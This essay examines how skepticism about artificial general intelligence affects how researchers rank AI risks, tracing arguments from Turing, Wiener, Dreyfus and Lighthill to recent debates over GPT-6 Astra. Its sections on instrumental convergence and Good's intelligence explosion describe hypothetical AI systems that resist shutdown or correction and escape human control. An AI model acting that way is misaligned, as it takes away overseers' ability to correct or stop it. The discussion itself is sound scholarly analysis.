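# How beliefs that AI cannot become general shape researchers' safety priorities

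## What it means to say that AI cannot become general

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. Since the 1950s, some researchers and philosophers have argued that no such system can exist, that the methods of their day cannot produce one, or that it is a long way off. People who hold any of these views are capability skeptics. Their views matter for safety because only some of AI's dangers require a very capable system. Present harms, such as those caused by a biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives unsafe medical advice, occur at AI's current level of ability. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests, requires much more ability. So do most of the routes by which AI might pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent,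 severe loss of humanity's prospects.

Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers run text through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They can also connect it to other software so that it works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

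People's views on whether this approach can lead to general AI depend a lot on how they see word prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it is special among training tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports his reasoning that good predictions require grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters this one narrow task picks up a broad range of abilities. Many skeptics think the same training produces a machine that has only learned which words tend to follow which.

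### Definitions of general AI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this using ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, equates AGI with the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

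The choice of definition matters because the same system can pass under one and fail under another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize had tested Astra on small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's tools for carrying its reasoning from one move to the next, and at most 62.7 percent with a plain interface that preserved only the notes it saved. With OpenAI's tools, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, on the grounds that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the real world does not. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the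 AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the language models of the time were already general. They start from a definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. On their reading of "general", a skeptic who said in 2020 that language models would never become general was already wrong by early 2026, while on ARC Prize's reading the question was still open after Astra.

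Definitions of general AI also differ in the dangers they imply. OpenAI's definition includes autonomy. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave it out, comparing a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when people consulted it and otherwise did nothing. A general system like this might put many people out of work or help a criminal plan a fraud, but it would not by itself bring about loss of control, which requires a system that pursues goals. Defining generality by economic value raises a separate problem. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, a system could become general, or stop being general, without changing at all.

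Generality is also different from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser notes that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, an AI well above human level, so someone who calls AGI a distant prospect may be talking about superintelligence.

### Impossible, impossible this way, or far off

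"AI cannot become general" can mean three different things. The strongest claim is that general AI is impossible in principle. A more modest claim is that current methods will not produce it, however much data and computing power developers add. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The weakest claim is that general AI is far off.

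People shift without noticing between three claims about general AI: that it is impossible in principle, that current methods cannot produce it, and that it is far off. A list of things language models get wrong is evidence about language models, but it is weak evidence about what some other design could do. A researcher can also think that current methods are a dead end and still expect general AI within ten years, if they expect somebody to find a better method. The three claims have very different implications for safety. If general AI is impossible in principle, the dangers that depend on it will never arise. If only the current methods fail, those dangers depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If general AI is merely far off, all of those dangers remain but will arise later.

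The grounds for these claims also vary, and some are philosophical, concerning what thinking or understanding is. In the discussion under the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a big enough look-up table could produce the right typed answer to anything, and nobody would call the table intelligent. That seems correct, and it is a fair objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. But an argument of this kind can be right without reducing the danger, since a table that reliably produced the best move for seizing a power grid would be just as harmful without understanding anything.

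Mathematical arguments are meant to be closer to proof. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that general AI is impossible. They reason roughly that computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so where nobody can obtain an adequate model, no amount of computing will help. Machine learning gets its models from samples of past data, and its guarantees hold only if later situations come from the same fixed distribution as the samples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human thought and its surroundings don't meet this condition because both are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along a single history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

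Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show what non-ergodic means. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the typical player loses about 5 percent a round, because over many rounds the growth factor per round tends to the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, which is about 0.95. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble.

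The last step of the argument is weak, because a system can perform well without a guarantee that it will. Landgrebe and Smith themselves grant that human brains, which they regard as physical systems, cope with non-ergodic environments without preparation. They do make a testable prediction, that models will fail on material absent from their training data. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence against it, though games with fixed rules are a far easier case than the open world Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

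Engineering grounds are more practical. They are that current systems lack a component, such as the long-term memory for which GPT-5 scored zero, or that they seem to need too many resources. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire Internet. These claims are the easiest to test, and they can quickly become outdated. For example, before it launched its games, ARC Prize had expected that the number of actions needed would continue to separate people from AI.

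### How a belief about capability enters a ranking of risks

How much priority a risk deserves depends on four things, and a simple product puts them together:

$$\text{priority} = P(C_T) \times P(H \mid C_T) \times S \times a$$

Here P(C_T) is the chance that the necessary capability exists by some date T, P(H | C_T) is the chance of harm if it does, S is the severity of the harm, and a is the share of the harm that work done now could avert. For a present harm, P(C_T) is 1 because the capability already exists. For loss of control, a capability skeptic gives P(C_T) a low value, which lowers the product.

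It shrinks to nothing only if the value is exactly zero. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on AI safety since the early 2010s, observes that most people who call superintelligence impossible still give it a small probability. He argues that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against their position. But if the stakes are infinite, every imaginable catastrophe gets infinite priority, so the argument can't rank them. If the stakes are large but finite, the ranking depends on the actual numbers, including the last factor.

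The belief about capability also affects that last factor. If general AI will come from some method nobody has invented yet, research on how to control today's systems may not carry over, which gives a skeptic a second reason to put it off. Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than general AI itself, so a long wait should be used to work on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, even though experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Both points depend on the assumption that useful work can start before anyone knows what the system will look like.

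If someone puts the first factor near zero, the risks that require general AI drop out of their ranking. Risks from unreliable or over-trusted systems move up, partly because attention and money are freed for them and partly because the skeptic expects a machine that does not understand its task to fail in places its users do not anticipate. Exaggerated claims about AI also become a risk, since they lead people to hand work to systems that cannot do it or to prepare for the wrong disaster. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate these priorities. They dismiss talk of AI destroying mankind as hyperbole and warn in the same paper that code written by language models has high error rates and too often causes outages once companies use it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a related argument, recounted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), that the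 current problems of AI deserve people's full attention. His conclusion needs the further premise that attention to existential risk takes attention away from current problems.

### Capability skeptics and risk skeptics

A risk skeptic doubts that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many capability skeptics are risk skeptics because they doubt that AI will become general, but a person can expect general AI soon and still think it will be safe. That person disputes the second factor, the chance of harm once general AI exists, and the dispute is mostly about two ideas.

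Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees alignment as the central challenge of advanced AI, ahead of intelligence itself. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a language model's goals directly. They reward behaviour during training, and the model may learn something that earned rewards there but leads to behaviour they did not intend in new situations.

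Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, protection of the agent's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice. Together, the two ideas imply that a capable, misaligned system might resist correction whatever its goal.

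Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes this reasoning without relying on any limit to what AI can do. He argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish it in a form strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney adds that the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. So the thesis is most useful for extremely capable systems. Although one can doubt it without doubting that AI can become general, anyone who doubts that such systems will exist has less reason to care about it.

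Yampolskiy's survey sorts objections to AI risk into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Skepticism about AI capability falls into two of them. "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" are objections about priorities, while "Superintelligence is Impossible" is a technical one. This split makes sense, because arguing only that AGI is far off disputes when to act and concedes that there may be something to act on. The survey is more useful as a catalogue of objections than as an assessment of them, since Yampolskiy likens skepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and answers most objections in a few lines. The longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies the objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, and so assumes from the start that they are wrong.

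Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, about 26 percent concerned forecasts, and only 11 percent concerned values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and an optimist on this question, agrees with Yampolskiy that human extinction is unacceptable. They differ on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and on whether people could recover from a failure. Ten of the speakers reached an optimistic conclusion by arguing that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is the role that capability skepticism plays in the formula. Podcast guests are an unusual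 sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

Priorities can also shape beliefs. In 1950, Alan Turing described this pattern as the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Yampolskiy suspects something similar among AI researchers and companies, whose income and reputation depend on nobody obstructing their work. The same suspicion applies to everyone else. A company that is raising money gains when people believe that general AI has arrived, a safety researcher's career may depend on its being near, and someone who has spent years studying biased decisions by existing software has little reason to welcome another danger that competes for attention. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42 percent of the AI experts agreed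 that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. That answer correlated strongly with their other beliefs about AI risk, which would be expected whether beliefs shape priorities or priorities shape beliefs.

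## 1950 to 1980: early arguments that computers could not think, and what their authors feared

The "heads in the sand" objection comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which set the terms of the debate. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. His date was about 25 years too early: in 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73 percent of the time.

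Turing then answered nine objections. A few, such as the theological objection that God gives souls to people and not to machines, have dropped out of the scientific debate. Most have persisted, including the objections that a machine might write a sonnet but would feel nothing, that it could never be kind or fall in love, that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation, and that mathematics sets limits on machines that do not apply to minds. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known version of the mathematical argument in 1961.

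The most durable objection was Ada Lovelace's. In her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, she wrote that the machine would not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that someone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still not know what it will do. Turing had written a short program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

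Unlike the other objections Turing discussed in 1950, "Heads in the sand" infers from the danger of thinking machines that they are impossible. Turing thought it too weak to require refutation and suggested that people who held it needed consolation. But he took the fear itself seriously. In a 1951 talk, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, counts him among the first computer scientists to give such a warning.

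### Wiener and Samuel

Lovelace's objection was still the usual view in the 1960s. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought this view was dangerous. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed the risks of machines because they assumed that humans could always interfere with anything they had made.

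His counterexample was a program for playing checkers. The simplest sort of game program gives each possible move a score,

$$V = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

where each f measures something about the position, such as pieces gained or mobility, and each w is the weight that the programmer gives it. A learning program also goes back over the record of past games and changes the weights to those that best separate wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, the checkers program could clearly beat the person who had written it. The programmer chose the factors, but the weights came out of the games.

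Wiener then argued that people could lose control of a machine that was no smarter than they were. Controlling anything requires information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the brain gets no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. People are in a similar situation when a machine takes in data and acts on it faster than they can follow, and they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Learning makes this worse because the designer no longer clearly understands how the machine reaches its decisions. Wiener wrote that people therefore need to make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

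His first example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he found out that he should have stopped six months earlier. His second was a machine that had learned to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. This example was fairly realistic. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, points out that a president who had sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them, while a decision to fire missiles took minutes and was irreversible.

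Wiener's account of loss of control changes where that risk belongs in a ranking. A machine that outwits all of humanity is a danger only if somebody builds one. The danger Wiener described requires only speed, a badly chosen purpose and people willing to hand over something important, so a skeptic about AI's capabilities has no special reason to dismiss it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. In a passage quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will, so "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel agreed with much of what Wiener said about machines' abilities, and could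 imagine a program that changed its own rules or a machine that designed a better machine. But he thought it would still be carrying out instructions, and he saw an unbridgeable gap between that and having a will of its own. In a 1960 newspaper headline that Freethink reproduces, IBM's experts said that electronic brains offered no threat.

Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, the bottle factory in Wiener's example still goes bankrupt. In each of Wiener's examples, the trouble arises because the machine carries out its instructions, not because it wants something for itself. Samuel's premise can therefore be true while his conclusion, that there is little to fear, is false.

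The other half of Samuel's argument, that nothing comes out that has not been put in, is ambiguous in the way Turing had noticed. It could mean that program and data together determine the output, which is true (leaving aside breakdowns and random numbers) but not reassuring. It could also mean that the programmer foresees the output or would approve of it. Samuel's own program is a counterexample to that claim, because he could not foresee the moves it used to beat him.

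His remark about subsidiary intentions weakens his case further. A machine that works out for itself which intermediate steps serve its assigned purpose may conclude that staying switched on is one of them. This is roughly the idea of instrumental convergence, and it follows from Samuel's own premises, although he thought the danger imaginary. He also admitted one possible exception, which applies to today's language models. Nobody would know the internal connections of a large neural network, so its behaviour might be unpredictable and therefore dangerous. The networks of 1960 were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a brain, and he said only that practical machines of this kind would call for a much closer look.

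A more sensible version of Samuel's position is that people are always at fault, so the remedy lies with them too. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, argued this in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener. He said that a computer in irresponsible hands is dangerous just as a knife is, and that nobody would ban knives. Wiener would have agreed that people are responsible, but his argument was about machines that, unlike a knife, keep going after the person using them stops.

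Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for an editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writing an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. By then Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do, so he was skeptical of the risk but hardly of the capability. He contrasted the alarmed Wiener of 1960 with the sensible one of 1952, who had thought computers far too crude compared with a brain to have a will, and had located the danger in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The contrast is weaker than Samuel made it. Wiener also blamed human shortcomings in the 1960 article, and according to Freethink, he had already warned in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times* that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. By 1960 he seems to have changed his estimate of what machines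 could learn. No catastrophe had occurred by 1981, but that did not settle whether Samuel was right, because Wiener's warning was conditional. In November 1979 a training scenario on the computers of the American missile warning system made a huge Soviet attack appear on the screens. Officers could still make the kind of human check that Wiener feared losing, and when they checked the radars and satellites they found no attack.

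### Good's intelligence explosion

Samuel had mentioned in passing a machine that designs a better one. This was the main idea of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. Good (1962) suggested that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and one equal to the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively.

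In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

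Whether there is an explosion depends on how much harder each redesign is than the last, which the definition of ultraintelligence does not settle. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every redesign is equally hard, they take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and all of them fit into four years. If each is twice as hard as the last, every redesign takes two years and progress is steady.

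*TASRA* credits Good with pointing out the threat of losing control in this way. His proviso about docility supports that reading, but the paper as a whole doesn't really, since it opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. He was wrong, and in the 1990s he wrote that the word "survival" should probably be replaced by "extinction". His case shows that in this period a strong belief in general AI could go with either hope or fear.

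### Dreyfus on rules, bodies and know-how

By the late 1960s, leaders of the field were giving such warnings too. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1968 that machines might soon learn to improve their own ability to solve problems, and that it might be hard to perfect a reliable "governor" to restrain the resulting acceleration. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus read this as more salesmanship. He had compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, and he expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972). There he quotes Minsky's warning and comments that it is high time to measure the field's prophecies against reality.

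The reality was poor. Five American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences saw no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system. Dreyfus found the same curve everywhere, quick success on easy cases followed by a halt, and he asked why the researchers stayed so confident. His answer was that they took four things for granted:

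- The biological assumption is that the brain works by on/off operations, like switches. Dreyfus cited evidence that what matters in a nerve is often the rate of its pulses, which varies continuously.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules for handling bits of information. People who recognise a face or follow a conversation do not notice themselves using rules. If they used them unconsciously, they would need further rules for applying the rules, and so on without end.
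- The epistemological assumption is that everything people know could be written as formal rules, whether or not they follow any. Dreyfus thought this failed for skills. A good cook goes by taste and cannot turn that know-how into instructions.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which means what it does independently of the rest. Dreyfus held that facts have meaning only within a situation.

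His example of the last point was a knife. To determine whether a knife matters, and how, a program must identify the setting, such as a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. But it can identify a kitchen only by picking out the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some wider context, which it must also identify. He argued that people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation. Their bodies have needs, which make some things stand out and leave others in the background. A programmer could not just type these needs in, because people often find out what they needed only when they get it. Someone who falls in love, for example, did not previously need that particular person. Human concerns also shape everything a person notices, whereas a program consults its list of objectives only at set points.

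He ruled out less than his title suggests. He accepted that an artificial body with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would be intelligent, but he argued against trying to achieve intelligence by programming digital computers with explicit rules and facts. He thought such programs could handle rote associations and simple formal problems such as logic, and could partly handle complex formal problems such as chess. He thought they could not handle everyday activities that are regular without following rules, and his main example was understanding ordinary language.

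Dreyfus therefore did not worry about superintelligence. At the end of a chapter on human needs, he warned instead that if the computer becomes the model for how people think of themselves, and machines cannot be like people, then people may gradually become like machines. The risk, he wrote, is "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings". His claim that machines cannot match people rules out the first danger, but the second depends on it, because people would lose nothing by resembling a machine if a machine could have every human ability. As evidence, he pointed out that psychologists had begun to describe the mind as a programmed information processor. They had, but that falls far short of showing that the population would think less well, and he did not try to assess how large that gap was.

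### How Dreyfus and Simon fared

Dreyfus most enjoyed attacking the forecasts of Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell. Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. According to Dreyfus, the chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost its last official game to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He also pointed out that Wiener had told a conference in 1959 that chess machines could match master play into the middle of the game. In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

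Simon was wrong mostly about timing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1996, an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Only the psychology forecast came partly true on schedule. Even Dreyfus conceded that many psychologists had begun to describe the mind in terms of computing.

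Dreyfus's critics liked to cite a chess game he lost in 1967 to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus rightly protested that he was a rank amateur and that his 1965 report had said only that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was true when he wrote it. The game therefore proves little. But he should have been embarrassed by his next claim, made in the book, that MacHack seemed to have reached saturation, just as one would expect given the limits of digital computers, because chess programs then improved for decades. Seymour Papert of MIT, in the mocking reply *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacked another claim, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. An engineer at Bell Labs had one playing in the 1980s.

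Dreyfus diagnosed the problems with the language methods of 1972 well, but he was wrong about what any successful method would need. Programmers never managed to write down the rules and facts behind ordinary understanding, and the systems that now cope with ambiguous sentences learned to do it from examples, much as Dreyfus thought people do. He had even noted that a computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that this would be nothing like the programs he was criticising. But he also concluded that a machine able to use natural language would need a body so that it could be at home in the world. Language models now translate, disambiguate and converse on digital computers without a body.

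In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed several famous predictions about AI, including Dreyfus's 1965 report and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The Dartmouth organisers knew more about computers than almost anyone, yet they thought ten people could make a significant advance on some of the main problems in one summer. Armstrong and his colleagues rated Dreyfus, an outsider, much higher because he had seen real limits of the AI of his day that the people working on it had missed. They concluded that experts in the field are overconfident. Someone who is right about the next ten years can be just as overconfident in concluding that he is right about the next fifty.

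### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside view of AI and published his report in 1973. He saw value in automation for specific purposes and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly about building general-purpose robots. He wrote that nothing in the field had had the impact its researchers had promised.

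Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. When a program looks ahead by trying every option, the number of sequences it must examine multiplies at each step. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 35¹⁰, or 2.8 million billion, sequences. A computer that checked a million per second would take 87 years. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time. Methods that worked on a toy problem would therefore fail on a realistic one. Lighthill thought the only solution was for people to build in their own detailed knowledge of each subject, which gives up on generality.

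The arithmetic is correct, and Minsky had made much the same point in 1961, but it applies only to programs that try every sequence of moves. Lighthill treated a real obstacle to that technique as an obstacle to the goal. A program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has. In the best case, it then needs to examine only about twice 35⁵ sequences, which takes under two minutes instead of 87 years. Good judgement about which positions are promising cuts the search much further, and that judgement need not come from a human expert. Samuel's program had already learned some of its own, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules alone to play chess better than the best existing programs.

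After the report, the council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, until a new government programme revived it in 1983. This is probably the clearest case in the period of a belief about what AI could do determining how research was funded. The council was concerned about wasting its budget, a reasonable worry on the evidence of 1973, and did not consider the control of advanced machines.

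### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to dislike much of AI research, but his case against it did not depend on its failures. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, and it disturbed Weizenbaum that people confided in it anyway. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs to provide therapy automatically.

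In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He objected to replacing a person with a computer in any task that calls for respect, understanding or love, such as therapy or the work of a judge. He also objected to applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, unless the application met a need that nothing else could. Like Dreyfus, he thought that a machine without a human body and upbringing would have an intelligence alien to ours, and that people were too ready to see themselves as machines. Dreyfus inferred that machines would fail at human tasks, but Weizenbaum worried that they would perform well enough for institutions to hand the tasks over. He also returned to Wiener's theme in a chapter on programs so large, and patched by so many people, that nobody understood them any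 longer, though organisations still relied on their results.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly, calling it moralistic and vague. He was right that it was vague. A claim that computers ought not to do a job needs a reason that still applies when they do it better than the people available, and a patient with no therapist might prefer a program to nothing. Weizenbaum essentially answered that being treated by something that cannot care about you is itself a harm. One can reject that, but his argument has an advantage over those of Dreyfus and Lighthill, because a later program's good performance could not refute it. More people would confide in a better imitation, so the question of whether computers ought to do such work would matter more.

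## 2009 to 2019: superintelligence judged too distant or too mindless to fear

For most of the thirty years after Weizenbaum's book, AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech, and few wrote about losing control of machines. Outsiders revived the subject. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that machines would far exceed human intelligence within decades and transform civilisation. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such machines could wipe out humanity unless people first worked out how to control them. Many leading AI researchers thought the worry misplaced. Some argued that superintelligence was too far off to think about, and others that a machine has no mind and therefore no motive to harm anyone.

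### Too far off to work on

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent skeptics about the danger from superintelligence. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of their new methods for modifying genes. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent, fast-moving problem, while AI scientists openly called their own field's pace somewhat disappointing.

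The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, and about large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability for either, and hardly any argument beyond the slow pace of the field. The panel wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. But the group that discussed these fears also proposed telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, which seems premature because the work that might have shown how unlikely they were had not begun.

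In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. That was a reasonable basis for changing their minds, but it also shows that the panel's earlier confidence had rested on little more than extrapolation from a period of slow progress.

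In February 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known statement of the argument that superintelligence is too distant to fear. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now people may have colonised Mars and may be dying there of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was both predicting that dangerous AI is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away and claiming that nobody can do any useful research on it yet.

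Ng's evidence for the forecast was machine translation. Programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He was right about the inefficiency, and language models still train on vastly more text than anyone reads. But an inefficient learner can become very good with enough data and computing power, and language models now translate well. Ng also undercut his forecast in a written answer for Quora, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence*, where he admitted that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and that none of them could predict when one would come.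 If he couldn't predict when a breakthrough would come, he couldn't be confident of a wait of several centuries.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a good reply to the Mars comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and universities already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

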